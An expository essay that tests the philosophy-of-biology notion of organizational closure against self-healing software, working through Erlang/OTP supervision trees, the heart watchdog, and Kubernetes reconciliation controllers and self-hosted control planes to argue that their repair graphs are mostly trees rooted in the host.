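# Supervision Trees, Reconciliation Loops and Self-Healing Infrastructure: Does Designed Mutual Repair Amount to Organizational Closure?

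## What organizational closure requires

Much of the software behind websites, telephone switches and data centres includes programs that monitor other programs. When a monitored program crashes, the one monitoring it starts a fresh copy, and the service continues without human intervention. Engineers call infrastructure built this way self-healing. Examples include the supervisors of Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson developed for telephone switches; the controllers of Kubernetes, a system that runs software across a cluster of machines; and, more recently, platforms that start, store and restart AI agents.

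In many of these systems, the component that monitors others is itself monitored, and the repairs begin to look mutual. Calling such a system "self-healing" assumes that it maintains itself rather than being maintained by something else. Philosophers of biology have a stricter notion, organizational closure, which a system has when its parts jointly produce and maintain what each of them needs to exist and work. A living cell is the standard case. Its enzymes, membrane and protein-making machinery all wear out, and the cell's own activity replaces them. Whether any software meets the same condition depends a good deal on how one defines it, and the people who did most to define it were thinking about cells.

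### From self-production to closure

Cuciniello (2026), in *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?*, traces the idea to Kant, who described organisms as beings whose parts form a whole by producing and shaping one another. Kant doubted that natural science could ever explain such beings. Later theorists were less pessimistic, and two of their proposals still guide discussion of the subject.

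In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela contrasted two kinds of machine, a term they used broadly enough to include animals. An autopoietic (self-making) machine is a network of processes that produces the components needed to keep the network running and separate it from its surroundings. An allopoietic machine produces something other than itself. A cell is autopoietic because it makes its own parts, whereas a car produces movement and gets its parts from a factory. Most software is clearly allopoietic. A web server, for example, produces web pages. Software that restarts its own parts is harder to classify because its products include running copies of those parts, and Maturana and Varela's contrast alone does not settle the question.

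Robert Rosen, an American theoretical biologist, was more exact about what a system has to produce itself. He represented a reaction that turns a substance A into a product B with the help of an enzyme f as a mapping, f: A → B. In terms he borrowed from Aristotle, A is the material cause of B because it supplies the matter, and f is the efficient cause because it brings the change about without becoming part of the product. But enzymes decay, so something has to make f, and something has to make whatever makes f. As Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, this threatens an infinite regress, which stops only if the chain loops back and the system itself produces the last catalyst. Rosen called a system closed to efficient causation when every efficient cause at work in it is also a product of it, and he held that organisms are exactly the material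 systems with this property. His further conclusions about what a computer can and cannot simulate remain in dispute, but one can use the definition without them.

Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, adopt Rosen's distinction but find it too abstract for identifying the efficient causes in an actual system. Their solution, closure of constraints, is the most developed definition of organizational closure, and Cuciniello considers it central to current work on biological autonomy. Some of its critics think the definition is far too broad.

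### Processes and constraints

A process, in this theory, is a physical transformation: a chemical reaction, or oxygen travelling from the lungs to the tissues. (Programmers use the same word for a running program. That is a software process, and a different thing.) A constraint is something that shapes a process while staying unchanged over the time the process takes. Montévil and Mossio's definition has two conditions. Take a process in which A becomes B, and a time scale τ. An object C is a constraint on that process at τ if and only if

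1. the process under C's influence differs, as far as B is concerned, from the process without it, at τ; and
2. the features of C that make this difference stay the same throughout the process, at τ.

An enzyme meets the first condition because it greatly speeds up a reaction that might otherwise take centuries. It meets the second because the reaction leaves it unchanged. The substance it acts on fails the second condition because the reaction uses it up.

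Whether an enzyme meets this definition depends on the time scale. During a reaction it changes, binding to its target and gaining or losing electrons before it returns to its original shape. Over much longer periods it decays. It is unchanged only when considered across one whole reaction, and both conditions must hold at that same τ. A bacterium may digest lactose indefinitely with the enzyme lactase, but the relevant time scale is how long it needs to digest a given quantity.

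A constraint therefore contributes no matter or energy, but channels a flow that comes from somewhere else. Montévil and Mossio reconcile this with the heart, which pushes the blood, by distinguishing the heart's chemical energy from its architecture. The energy stored in the muscle cells belongs to the process, because each beat uses some of it. The constraint is the architecture, which turns that energy into directed movement and is still there after the beat.

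A program that restarts another program seems to qualify as a constraint, although Montévil and Mossio do not apply the concept to software in this way. At the scale of a single restart, the watcher determines whether the crashed program runs again, and the restart leaves the watcher unchanged. This is a weak requirement, since even a sloping board is a constraint on the ball that rolls down it.

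### Dependence, and a loop of three

The rolling ball does not build or repair the board. Closure requires constraints to depend on other constraints, and the definition of dependence adds a second time scale. C1 depends on C2 when C1 is a constraint at τ1 and C2, at τ2, constrains a process that produces features C1 needs for its role, features that would not appear without that process. Montévil and Mossio call C2 generative for C1. Their example is the production of an enzyme. Ribosomes, the cell's protein-building machines, assemble the enzyme by following a strand of messenger RNA. Neither the ribosomes nor the strand is used up, so the enzyme depends on both.

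A pipeline is not enough for closure. If one machine on an assembly line works on what the previous machine hands over, their processes depend on each other, but neither machine builds the other. The definition covers both repair and replacement, and which of the two is happening often depends on the unit one considers. For example, a body repairs a tissue by replacing individual cells. So the fact that a restart discards the old software process and creates a new one does not by itself count against closure.

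Dependence can also be direct or indirect. C1 depends directly on C2 if the process that C2 constrains is the last one required, at that scale, to produce at least one feature that C1 needs. For example, messenger RNA directly affects the number of copies of an enzyme, but it affects the enzyme's final shape only indirectly, since other proteins act on the enzyme afterwards.

A set of constraints is closed, then, when

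1. each member depends directly on at least one other member of the set;
2. each member has at least one other member that depends on it, directly or not; and
3. the set cannot be split into two sets that are each closed.

A system that meets the first two conditions has what Montévil and Mossio call overall closure. If it also meets the third, its closure is strict. A band of people in which some hunt and others cook has overall but not strict closure, because the hunters and cooks need one another but each person's body is already a closed system.

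A heavily simplified cell, which is an illustration and not an example from their paper, shows how the conditions work together. Let an arrow mean "helps to produce or maintain":

ribosome → enzyme → membrane → ribosome

The ribosome builds the enzyme, the enzyme speeds up the reaction that supplies the membrane's fats, and the membrane holds the ribosome's ingredients together while they assemble. The set is strictly closed because each member depends on another member and supports another, and no smaller group inside the loop is closed. The times below are round figures chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

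| Constraint | Depends on | Time its production takes | Time over which it does its work | Work minus production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enzyme | Ribosome | 20 s | 0.01 s | −19.99 s |
| Membrane | Enzyme | 0.01 s | 120 s | +119.99 s |
| Ribosome | Membrane | 120 s | 20 s | −100 s |

The last column adds up to zero, as it must in any single loop, because each constraint's production time is the working time of the one before it, so the differences cancel. Unless all the differences are zero, at least one must be positive and at least one negative. Montévil and Mossio state generally that a closed system needs both slow dependence, in which the maker works more slowly than the thing made, and fast dependence, in which it works faster. Slow dependence is easier to achieve because the maker barely changes on the timescale of the thing it makes. The membrane in the table has the harder kind,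 fast dependence. It must hold for two minutes while its maker works in hundredths of a second, so the fast reaction has to continue steadily throughout. *Scaffolding layered control architectures through constraint closure* (Wilson and Prescott, 2022) gives a summary in which every constraint depends on something slower and generates something faster, but this cannot be literally true of any finite loop.

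Removing the arrow from the membrane to the ribosome leaves a chain, which has no closure. The enzyme still has an arrow in and an arrow out, but it no longer belongs to any set in which every member has both. Closure therefore requires more than a component that both makes something and is itself made, which is easy to miss when examining a repair system one component at a time.

Arrows can also cross the edge of the loop. Suppose the cell sits in a flask whose walls keep its broth from draining away, and it secretes a toxin that acts on its neighbours but does nothing for the cell. The flask helps maintain the loop but does not depend on it, so it lies outside the closed set. So does the toxin, which the loop produces but does not depend on. The set is still closed despite these links. Montévil and Mossio's own illustration has the same form, and only the middle three of its five constraints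 make up the closed system.

A closed system can therefore still depend on its surroundings. A cell would die if it stopped taking in food and giving off heat and waste. Montévil and Mossio insist that closure always holds relative to surrounding conditions, including outside constraints that the system did not make. A data centre that draws electricity from the grid, or a program that runs on a processor it did not build, may therefore still contain a closed set, with the grid or the processor outside it. Such a set would not be enough to make the software alive, since on their account every organism is closed but a closed system need not be an organism.

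### Feedback, cycles and flames

Rubin and colleagues complain that people keep confusing organizational closure with feedback. A feedback loop measures some quantity, compares it with a target and acts to shrink the gap, as both bodies and thermostats do. Mossio and Bich (2014) argue in *What makes biological organisation teleological?* that such regulation presupposes the system it steadies. It can keep a variable within bounds without producing the sensor or the switch that does the keeping. *The Triadic Principle of Biology* (Ametaj, 2026) otherwise states an untested hypothesis, but it makes this point well: a system could sense, regulate and act without error and still dissolve if nothing maintained its boundary or regenerated the catalysts behind the regulation.

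Rubin and colleagues apply the argument to present-day AI. They grant that agents with memory and tools have many loops, but reply that these loops do not regenerate the constraints that make them possible. That seems right about a model adjusting its behaviour to what it observes, but less obviously right about infrastructure that restarts its own components, because there the loop sometimes produces one of its own working parts.

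A circle of causes is not enough for closure either. Rain feeds rivers, rivers feed the sea, and the sea feeds the clouds. Mossio and Bich deny that this is closure, because each stage turns into the next, while the things that steer the water, such as the slope of the ground, come from outside the cycle. A river does affect what constrains it by carving its bed, but the water would keep circulating if it carved nothing. Their counterfactual test, which transfers easily to machines, is whether the conditions for the cycle would still hold if the cycle had no effect on them.

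A candle flame does better on this test. Mossio and Bich cite the philosopher Mark Bickhard's description of how it keeps itself going. The flame stays hot enough to burn, vaporises more wax, and creates an air current that brings in oxygen and carries off waste. Without these effects it goes out. On their reading, however, a flame supplies at most one constraint, its own overall structure, and the rest depends on the wick, wax and air. In the graph it would be a single point with an arrow back to itself, but the definition of closure requires at least one *other* member. Several physicists and philosophers reject even that single arrow, because they think outside conditions already determine everything the flame does. Mossio and Bich have defended the more generous reading elsewhere, and they regard the question as open.

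*On the origin of autonomy (2014)* identifies flexibility as the advantage a cell gains from having many constraints where the flame has one. A system that makes a variety of its own constraints can adjust how it maintains itself in a variety of ways, with different parts making distinguishable contributions. But a change in one part disturbs the others, and without some form of regulation the whole system may drift until it breaks up.

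Heylighen, Beigi and Busseniers (2022), in *The role of self-maintaining resilient reaction networks in the origin and evolution of life*, instead distinguish cells from flames by their resilience. They argue that both maintain themselves, but that cells are far more resilient because they have negative feedback, reserves of resources and more than one way of producing the same thing. The choice between these accounts matters for software. Good infrastructure has all three safeguards and survives faults that a flame would not, so by resilience it is close to a cell. But resilience is little evidence that different constraints produce one another, because a system could recover from ten thousand crashes a day even if all its repairs originated in a component that nothing inside the system could rebuild.

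### Three questions for software

To apply the definition to a real system, one has to draw a graph with an arrow to each part that can fail from whatever rebuilds it. Each arrow should start from a specific component and identify the step it controls. "The platform restarts it" is too vague because it doesn't identify which component does the restarting. One then has to find what rebuilds that component, and so on, until the arrows either form a loop or trace back to a component with no incoming arrow, which nothing in the system rebuilds.

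Anything the system never rebuilds has to be removed from the graph before anyone looks for a loop. For software, this is bound to include much of the host, meaning whatever the system runs on but does not build, such as the operating system, hardware, power and network. It may also include the stored program from which every fresh copy starts. Having many such parts does not rule out closure, just as a cell can be closed without making its flask, but removing them may also remove most of the arrows in the graph.

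The remaining question is who or what sets the standard of repair, which determines what counts as a fault and as a successful repair. According to Mossio and Bich, a closed system sets its own standard because it must behave in certain ways to continue existing. A knife's purpose, by contrast, is to cut, and that purpose doesn't include staying in existence, even if its owner keeps it sharp. A program that restarts another program follows a description of what should be running, and a person usually wrote that description.

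## How Erlang supervisors restart failed software processes

Engineers guard against hardware faults by running several copies of a machine, so that a spare can take over when one breaks. This doesn't protect against programming errors, because every copy runs the same faulty program. Joe Armstrong, one of Erlang's creators, made such errors the central problem of his thesis, *Making reliable distributed systems in the presence of software errors* (Armstrong, 2003), which came out of a research programme that began in 1981. In a later Stockholm keynote, Armstrong (2017) was still asking how to write software that works reasonably well despite its errors.

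### Isolation and "let it crash"

Armstrong's approach begins by isolating software processes from one another. An Erlang program consists of many small processes, often thousands, inside one running copy of the Erlang runtime. They share no memory and interact only by sending messages. *Let It Crash* (Verraes, 2014) quotes a passage from Armstrong's textbook in which Armstrong, a former physicist, compares this arrangement to the real world, where independent things also communicate through messages.

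In *Erlang A Language For Programming Reliable Systems*, Armstrong calls the resulting property strong isolation, meaning that an error in one software process does not affect the others. This means only that the error cannot corrupt their memory, since some of them may still be waiting for replies from the failed process. Armstrong adds that a software process should either do what it is supposed to do or fail as soon as possible, and that other software processes must be able to detect the failure and the reason for it.

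Supervisors detect crashes through links. When one of two linked software processes terminates, the runtime sends the other an exit signal containing the reason. An abnormal exit normally terminates the receiver too, so one crash can terminate a whole linked group. A software process can avoid this by "trapping exits", which turns the signal into an ordinary message. Supervisors trap exits, so they keep running when a child crashes and receive the reason for the crash.

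This allows programmers to write in the "let it crash" style. The code for a cache, for example, does not have to anticipate everything that could go wrong. If an error occurs, the code stops and a different software process deals with the failure. Armstrong's 2017 slides summarize the method in three rules: detect all errors and crash (he put three question marks after "crash"), try something simpler if the original task is impossible, and handle errors "remotely". The last rule makes sense because a software process that has failed may have bad data in its memory, and one that has terminated cannot repair anything.

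Restarting faulty software runs the same code again, but unlike copying the software, it can clear the cause of the fault, such as a corrupted value in memory, an unlucky order of messages or a dropped connection. If the program fails in the same way every time it starts, restarting it is useless.

### What a supervisor receives

Erlang comes with OTP, a set of libraries and design rules that includes a supervisor. The programmer writes a function called `init`, which a new supervisor calls to get its settings and a list of child specifications. A child is any process that the supervisor starts, either a worker, which does the application's own work, or another supervisor. According to Erlang/OTP's *Supervisor Behaviour*, each specification must contain an identifier and the function call that starts the child, while everything else in it has a default.

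The supervisor starts its children in the order they are listed and stops them in reverse, so a programmer can list a database connection before the processes that use it. Erlang/OTP's *supervisor behaviour (stdlib v8.0.4)* requires the function call in each specification to create the child and link to it, because without the link the supervisor would receive no exit signal.

Each child also has a restart type:

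- The supervisor always restarts a `permanent` child. This is the default.
- It restarts a `transient` child only after an abnormal exit. The reasons `normal` and `shutdown` do not count as abnormal.
- It never restarts a `temporary` child.

The restart type therefore determines which terminations count as faults. When a child process finishes its work and exits normally, the supervisor replaces it if it is permanent but not if it is transient.

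A supervisor's restart strategy determines what happens to its other children when one needs restarting. Sometimes the supervisor must stop healthy ones too. By default, it sends a healthy worker a `shutdown` signal and kills it if it hasn't exited within five seconds. A child supervisor gets unlimited time because it must stop its own children first.

### A cache failure under each strategy

Take a supervisor with three permanent children, listed in this order: a database connection, a cache that keeps copies of database results, and a request handler that reads from the cache. The cache crashes. (The example is an illustration, but the behaviour follows the OTP documentation.)

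| Strategy | What the supervisor stops | What it then starts | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| `one_for_one` | Nothing | Cache | Database connection, request handler |
| `rest_for_one` | Request handler | Cache, then request handler | Database connection |
| `one_for_all` | Request handler, then database connection | Database connection, cache, request handler | Nothing |

The right restart strategy depends on how the handler finds the cache. Each Erlang process has its own address, so the new cache has a different address from the old one. If the handler saved the old address when it started, under `one_for_one` it keeps sending messages to a cache that no longer exists. `rest_for_one` fixes this by restarting the handler, which then obtains the new address. If the handler looks up the cache by a registered name each time, `one_for_one` is enough. `one_for_all` would also work,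 but it breaks a working database connection, which is justified only if the connection holds something that depended on the old cache. Under any of these strategies, the new cache starts empty unless its own code refills it.

Restart types can change these results. If the programmer had marked the handler `temporary`, a `rest_for_one` supervisor would stop it while repairing the crashed cache and never restart it, even though the handler was healthy.

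The fourth strategy, `simple_one_for_one`, requires all the children to run the same code, so it does not suit these three. It would suit a design with a separate handler for each request. The supervisor starts with no children, and other code calls it to add each handler. If a permanent handler crashes, the supervisor restarts only that handler.

If a supervisor dies and its parent creates a new one, the new supervisor calls `init` again and starts the children in the programmer's original list. Any children added while the old supervisor was running are lost, and any original children that someone removed come back.

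### When restarting fails

Each supervisor has a restart limit, by default one restart in any five seconds. If restarting a crashed child would exceed the limit, the supervisor stops all its children and then itself.

Suppose the cache reads a damaged file and crashes well within a second of every start. Its supervisor, the service supervisor, is a permanent child of a top supervisor with the same default limit. After the first crash, the service supervisor restarts the cache. The second crash exceeds the limit, so the service supervisor shuts down, along with the database connection and the handler. The top supervisor starts a new service supervisor, which has a restart count of zero and starts all three children. After the third crash, the new service supervisor restarts the cache. The fourth crash shuts down the service supervisor for the second time, which exceeds the top supervisor's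 limit, so the top supervisor shuts down as well.

None of this repairs the damaged file, but restarting more processes can fix other faults. If bad data held by the database connection had been crashing the cache, restarting the whole group would have fixed the problem, while restarting the cache alone would not.

According to Erlang/OTP's guide, when a child supervisor terminates because it exceeded its restart limit, its parent either restarts it or terminates as well. The guide's rules also allow the parent to keep running without restarting the child. A supervisor that exceeds its limit exits with the reason `shutdown`, and a parent does not restart a transient child that exits for that reason. A transient supervisor can therefore shut down with its whole branch while everything else continues to run. The guide uses a transient supervisor as an example specification but does not mention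 this consequence. In a repair graph, then, an arrow from parent to child can hold for some failures and not for others.

The top supervisor has no supervisor above it to take over when it exits, so its application terminates. If that application was started as permanent, all the other applications and the runtime terminate too. For example, in a log from the May 2012 mailing-list thread *How to debug "Kernel pid terminated"*, the permanent `kernel` application exited with the reason `shutdown`, and the runtime terminated with it. The poster suspected a lost connection to another runtime on the same machine but could not see why that should bring down everything. The supervision tree could no longer handle the fault, so any further repair had to come from outside the runtime.

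### Who restarts whom

With an arrow meaning "restarts", the graph for the example is

top supervisor → service supervisor → database connection, cache, request handler

The arrows form a tree in which each child has one supervisor, every arrow runs downwards, and no arrow points to the top supervisor. In a closed set, every member supports another member. The three workers restart nothing, so they can't belong to one. Without them, the service supervisor has nothing left to restart, so it can't belong either, and then neither can the top supervisor. The same process of elimination empties any finite tree, however many levels it has.

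The workers do depend on one another to operate, but they don't build one another. The handler needs the cache, and the cache needs the database connection, so the order of the list matters. The database connection only supplies the cache with data.

Children can also affect their supervisors. Repeated crashes can push a supervisor over its restart limit, which shuts it down, and since OTP version 24 a programmer can configure a supervisor to shut down when a child marked "significant" terminates. In both cases the child helps to end its supervisor but does not create a new one. The OTP guide warns that a child that tries to stop its own supervisor can cause a deadlock, because the supervisor waits for the child to exit while the child waits for the supervisor to stop.

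A programmer cannot make two standard supervisors restart each other by listing each as a child of the other. A supervisor finishes starting only after all its children have started, so the first would have to start the second, which would have to start another copy of the first, endlessly. Giving them fixed names would stop the regress, but only because the second attempt to use a name fails. Erlang itself does not rule out mutual repair. A worker could monitor its supervisor and start a replacement, but a programmer would have to write that code, and it would go against the usual OTP design.

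### Heart, and a possible loop of two

A supervision tree runs inside one Erlang runtime and stops when that runtime stops. To handle this, Erlang includes a separate program called heart. If someone starts the runtime with the `-heart` option, a process inside it sends regular heartbeats to heart. According to Erlang/OTP's *heart (kernel v11.0.3)*, if no heartbeat arrives for 60 seconds, the default limit, heart can kill the runtime and run a restart command. Someone has to store that command in the `HEART_COMMAND` setting before the runtime starts. Otherwise, heart prints a warning and does not restart the runtime.

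`heart` can restart the runtime. If the runtime also restarts `heart`, the two form the smallest loop that the definition of closure allows.

The runtime certainly starts heart. Ericsson's *heart*, an older version of the documentation, specifies that a module called `init` does so during system start-up. (This is a different thing from the `init` function that a supervisor calls.) In 2015 a user, Bogdan Andu, asked on the Erlang mailing list what happens after that. He had taken the documentation to mean that one heart program survives every crash and goes on to monitor each new runtime. Larsson (2015), in *Heart behavior*, confirmed a different sequence:

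1. The first runtime starts a heart program.
2. The first runtime crashes, and heart runs the restart command, which starts a second runtime.
3. The first heart program terminates.
4. The second runtime starts a heart program of its own, if the restart command includes `-heart`.

In *Heart behavior*, Andu (2015) reported that when he killed the runtime, heart restarted it immediately, but without `-heart` in the restart command the new runtime had no heart program to monitor it. Lukas Larsson replied that this was by design. The same behavior probably explains an earlier report, *-heart question*, in which eigenfunction (2012) killed the runtime once and saw it come back, then killed it again and found that heart had gone too.

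Each runtime starts a new heart program, and each heart program can start one new runtime, so the loop runs through successive copies. That does not by itself rule out closure, because closure allows for replacement. The more serious gap is that the documentation describes the runtime starting heart at start-up but does not specify whether a running runtime would replace a heart program that died. The evidence therefore does not show that the runtime repairs heart.

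If starting a program counts as producing it, which is open to dispute, the runtime and heart together have the form of strict closure, because each depends on the other. Neither is closed alone. The supervision tree remains outside this loop. The loop produces the tree, since a new runtime starts the applications again, but it does not depend on the tree, since heart could restart a runtime whose applications did nothing useful.

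Application code has some influence on the loop. It can register a check that must succeed before each heartbeat, so a failed check leads to a restart. It can also set a temporary command that heart uses instead of `HEART_COMMAND` for the next restart. Neither setting carries over to the new runtime, which goes back to `HEART_COMMAND` and has no registered check.

Heart and the runtime may also fail together. Letz (2015), in *HEART*, strongly advised against using heart on Linux, warning that because heart is an operating-system child process of the runtime, Linux can kill both at once when memory runs out. Vinoski (2010), in *erl -heart and Out Of Memory*, had seen many such memory failures on Linux but had never seen heart killed as well. These are two engineers' reports about different versions of Erlang, so they don't show how common the problem is. The risk is a good reason to want a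 watcher that doesn't depend on the runtime, but it doesn't count against closure, since a cell that has died outright can't rebuild itself either.

Letz recommended supervisord, an independent program that restarts others. Andersen (2015), in *HEART*, likewise described heart as a simple watchdog for systems where nothing else will restart the application. Many modern operating systems have a start-up program that also watches what it starts, and Andersen would leave heart switched off where one is available. The start-up program then restarts the runtime but is not restarted by it, so the graph is once again a tree with its root in the host.

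## How Kubernetes controllers repair a cluster

An Erlang supervisor keeps its list of children in its own memory and normally restarts them inside the same runtime. Kubernetes runs programs across many machines, any of which may fail, so the record of what should be running has to survive those failures. Kubernetes keeps this record in a shared store, and controllers compare it with what is actually running and correct the differences.

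### The parts of a cluster

A container is a packaged program that runs with its own files, largely isolated from other programs on the same machine. Kubernetes groups containers into Pods, which it creates, places and deletes as units. Most Pods hold one container, but a Pod can hold several that need to run together. Pods run on nodes, which are physical or virtual machines. Each node has a kubelet, a program that starts the containers in that node's Pods and restarts the ones that fail.

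The control plane manages the nodes. Its core components, according to Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture*, are these:

- The API server is the front end, through which the other components read and change the cluster's records.
- etcd is the database that stores those records, including the desired state.
- The scheduler chooses a node for each new Pod.
- The controller manager runs the built-in controllers. They are logically separate, but for simplicity they share one software process, so a crash stops all of them together.

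These components mostly work by changing records. For example, the controller for Jobs, which are one-off tasks, doesn't run containers itself. Kubernetes' *Controllers* explains that it has the API server create a Pod, and other components act on the new information. The Pod is only a record at first. The scheduler adds a node's name to the record, and the kubelet on that node then starts the containers.

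### Reconciliation

Most of these records have a `spec` field and a `status` field. The spec holds the desired state, which usually comes from a person. The status holds what Kubernetes last observed.

A ReplicaSet, for instance, is a record that calls for a certain number of identical Pods. (People normally write a higher-level record called a Deployment, and its controller creates the ReplicaSet.) An older edition of Kubebuilder's *What is a Controller*, part of the manual for a toolkit that programmers use to write controllers, sets out how the ReplicaSet controller works:

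1. The controller watches for changes to ReplicaSets and to the Pods they own.
2. A change triggers a round of reconciliation for one ReplicaSet. The reconciling code receives the ReplicaSet's name but no account of what changed.
3. The code reads the spec and lists the Pods that currently belong to the ReplicaSet.
4. If there are too few Pods it creates more, and if there are too many it deletes some.
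5. It writes what it found to the status, and the controller goes back to watching.

When someone creates a ReplicaSet with ten replicas, the first round finds no Pods, creates ten, and records that none are running yet. As the Pods start, they trigger further rounds, which update the status.

Withholding the details of the change in step 2 makes the method robust. If a controller created one Pod for every message about a dead one, a lost message would leave the cluster one Pod short, and a duplicate message would leave it with one too many. Kubernetes controllers are level-based, a term from hardware design meaning that they act on the current state, however it came about. A thousand Pod events can therefore lead to a single update. The software architecture project arc42 recommends combining change notifications with periodic checks, so that a missed notification delays a correction but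 cannot prevent it.

Restarts are harmless for the same reason. If a controller crashes after creating four of the ten Pods, its replacement finds four and creates the other six. The replacement also reads the latest list from the store, whereas a new Erlang supervisor goes back to the programmer's original list.

Level-based control has its own failures. According to arc42, a controller working from an outdated observation can temporarily undo a newer instruction, and two controllers managing the same field can overwrite each other's changes indefinitely. The method can also hide faults. A Kubernetes developer quoted in HackerNoon's *Level Triggering and Reconciliation in Kubernetes* mentioned bugs that went unnoticed because the control loop kept correcting their effects.

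The ReplicaSet controller's standard of repair is also quite crude. It identifies Pods by their labels. In an example from Kubernetes' *ReplicaSet*, three replicas are running when someone creates two unrelated Pods with a matching label, and the controller takes them over and immediately deletes them as surplus. If the unrelated Pods exist first, the controller keeps both and creates only one of its own, even though the three Pods then run different programs. If someone declares zero replicas, the controller deletes every Pod it owns, including healthy ones.

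### One lost node

The following hypothetical example uses the default timings from the Kubernetes documentation. A cloud provider runs the control plane, and the cluster has three nodes, all in one data-centre zone. A ReplicaSet specifies three replicas, and Pods A, B and C run on nodes 1, 2 and 3. Node 3 then loses power.

| Time after the failure | Component | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Kubelet on node 3 | Stops sending heartbeats |
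| About 50 s | Node controller | Marks node 3 as `Unknown` and as unreachable |
| About 350 s | Taint-eviction controller | Requests the deletion of Pod C |
| Shortly afterwards | ReplicaSet controller | Counts two Pods where the spec calls for three, and creates a record for Pod D |
| Next | Scheduler | Assigns Pod D to node 1 |
| Next | Kubelet on node 1 | Starts Pod D's container and reports that it is running |
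| Last | ReplicaSet controller | Updates the status to three running Pods |

The API server and etcd take part in every step after the first, because each component passes on its work by changing a record.

Almost all the delay is deliberate. The node controller checks every five seconds, but according to the Kubernetes documentation, by default it waits 50 seconds without contact before marking a node as `Unknown`. Kubernetes' *Taints and Tolerations* specifies that pods then stay assigned to the unreachable node for another 300 seconds, in case it comes back. During those five minutes the ReplicaSet controller still counts Pod C, so it doesn't create a replacement until Pod C is due for deletion.

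If node 3 had lost its network connection instead of its power, the request to delete Pod C could not have reached the kubelet there. Pod C might then have kept running after Pod D started, giving the cluster four working copies. A crashed container is much easier to repair, because the kubelet restarts it on the same node without involving the ReplicaSet controller.

The repair also depends on how many nodes fail. According to Kubernetes' *Nodes*, in a cluster of 50 nodes or fewer, evictions in a zone stop once at least three of its nodes, and at least 55 per cent of them, are unhealthy. In a cluster with five nodes in one zone, evictions would go ahead after the loss of one or two nodes but stop after the loss of three, or 60 per cent. If no node in the cluster seems healthy, the node controller treats the problem as a broken connection between the control plane and the nodes, and evicts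 nothing. Stopping evictions avoids a rush of replacements when the nodes are fine and the monitoring is at fault, but a small cluster that really has lost that many machines gets no replacement Pods from this mechanism until some of them return.

After a successful repair, the cluster still has only two nodes. A controller that adds nodes needs something outside the cluster to supply them. The Kubernetes project's summary of its self-healing features also excludes faults in the application and says that failed storage may need separate recovery steps.

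### What repairs the control plane

Controllers can't repair anything while the control plane is down, so production clusters usually run it on several machines. Several API servers can work at the same time, but two active copies of a controller might each create the same missing Pod. Kubernetes' *Leases* describes a system that keeps only one copy of the controller manager and one copy of the scheduler active while the others stand by.

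The copies choose a leader using a Lease, a record of the leader's name and the time it last renewed its claim. If the leader crashes, the renewals stop, the Lease expires, and a standby copy writes in its own name and starts work. It needs no information from the old leader because the desired state is in the store. Version 1.36 of Kubernetes has an experimental setting that lets a controller manager give up its Lease as it shuts down, so a standby can take over sooner. After a crash, the standby still has to wait for the Lease to expire. *KEP-4355*, a Kubernetes design proposal, assigns the election itself to a controller, which reconciles the leader's Lease with records of the available candidates.

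A standby copy takes over the failed leader's work but does not restart the leader. If nothing restarts the failed copies, the cluster eventually runs out of standbys.

etcd has a similar limitation. Its members each hold a copy of the data, and a change takes effect only when a majority has accepted it. Any two majorities share at least one member, so two halves of a divided network cannot both accept conflicting changes. With n members, a majority is ⌊n/2⌋ + 1, where the brackets mean rounding down. Three members need two and can survive one loss, and five need three and can survive two. Four members also need three, so adding a fourth member to a group of three does not let it survive any more losses.

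When etcd no longer has a majority of its members, it stops accepting changes. Pods already running can continue, but the controllers can no longer record a repair. If the lost members never return, someone has to restore the data, which is one reason the Kubernetes documentation tells administrators to have a backup plan. As long as a majority survives, it can copy the data to a new member, but something else must start that member.

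In many clusters the kubelet does the restarting. kubeadm, the project's standard installation tool, sets up the control-plane components as static Pods, which means that the kubelet reads their descriptions from files on the node's own disk. It can start and restart them even when no API server is running. The kubelet in turn normally runs under systemd, the start-up program on most Linux machines, which restarts it after a crash. With an arrow meaning "restarts", the graph is

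systemd → kubelet → API server, etcd, scheduler, controller manager

The control plane determines which application Pods the kubelet runs, but it does not start the kubelet or write the files for the static Pods, so repair runs in only one direction, from the host to the control plane. An ordinary Kubernetes cluster has far more parts than an Erlang application and repairs itself across machines, but the repair of its control plane is still a tree rooted in the host.

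### Clusters that host their own control plane

Some engineers tried to remove this dependence on static files. In a self-hosted cluster, the control-plane components run as ordinary Pods, so the cluster's own controllers replace them. The first ones have no controllers to start them, so bootkube (2017), a tool for launching such clusters, ran a temporary control plane just long enough to create the permanent one.

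Part of the appeal was that administrators could upgrade the control plane like any other program. In *Self Hosted Kubernetes*, a talk for the software company CoreOS, Pontoriero also listed self-healing among the design's features and proposed a program that would run as a Pod on each node and install new kubelets. The cluster would then have helped replace one of the programs it runs on.

The Kubernetes project introduced self-hosting as an option in kubeadm 1.8 and planned to make it the default in version 1.9 (Kubernetes, 2017). Later Kubernetes documentation still called the option experimental and warned that a self-hosted cluster could not recover from a reboot of its control-plane node without manual intervention. Self-hosting also left etcd as a static Pod, so the cluster did not host its own database. By version 1.36, Kubernetes' *kubeadm alpha* page, which covers experimental commands,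 no longer listed any.

A reboot was so damaging because the kubelet normally gets its list of Pods from the API server, and on a self-hosted control-plane node the API server is one of those Pods. After a reboot, the kubelet needs a running API server to find out which Pods to start, but the API server can't run until the kubelet starts it.

bootkube dealt with this by adding a program called the pod checkpointer, which saved descriptions of important running Pods as static files on the node. If one of those Pods stopped, the checkpointer activated the saved copy and let it run until the original returned or an API server confirmed that the Pod no longer belonged there. Talos' *Converting Control Plane*, a guide to leaving self-hosting, indicates how much depended on this program. Once administrators disable the checkpointer, they must not reboot the cluster until they have finished the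 conversion.

The checkpointer could not handle every failure. The recovery guide for bootkube lists four catastrophic ones: the loss of all API servers, all schedulers, all controller managers or all self-hosted etcd members. If every scheduler Pod is gone, for example, a controller can still create a record for a new one, but no scheduler is left to assign it to a node. To recover, an administrator ran one command to extract the control plane's configuration from a surviving API server or from etcd, then another to start a temporary control plane. If an external etcd had failed too, the administrator first had to restore it from a backup.

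Sidero Labs, which makes Talos, an operating system for Kubernetes, adopted bootkube and later abandoned it. Its *To self hosted and back again* puts much of the blame on upgrades. Some components, particularly the controller manager, could report that they were ready when they were about to fail. The cluster would then keep replacing good copies with bad ones. The checkpointer could also save the bad descriptions, after which only manual repair would work. A reconciliation loop that manages its own code can therefore spread a fault through itself, and spare copies don't protect it because they receive the same update.

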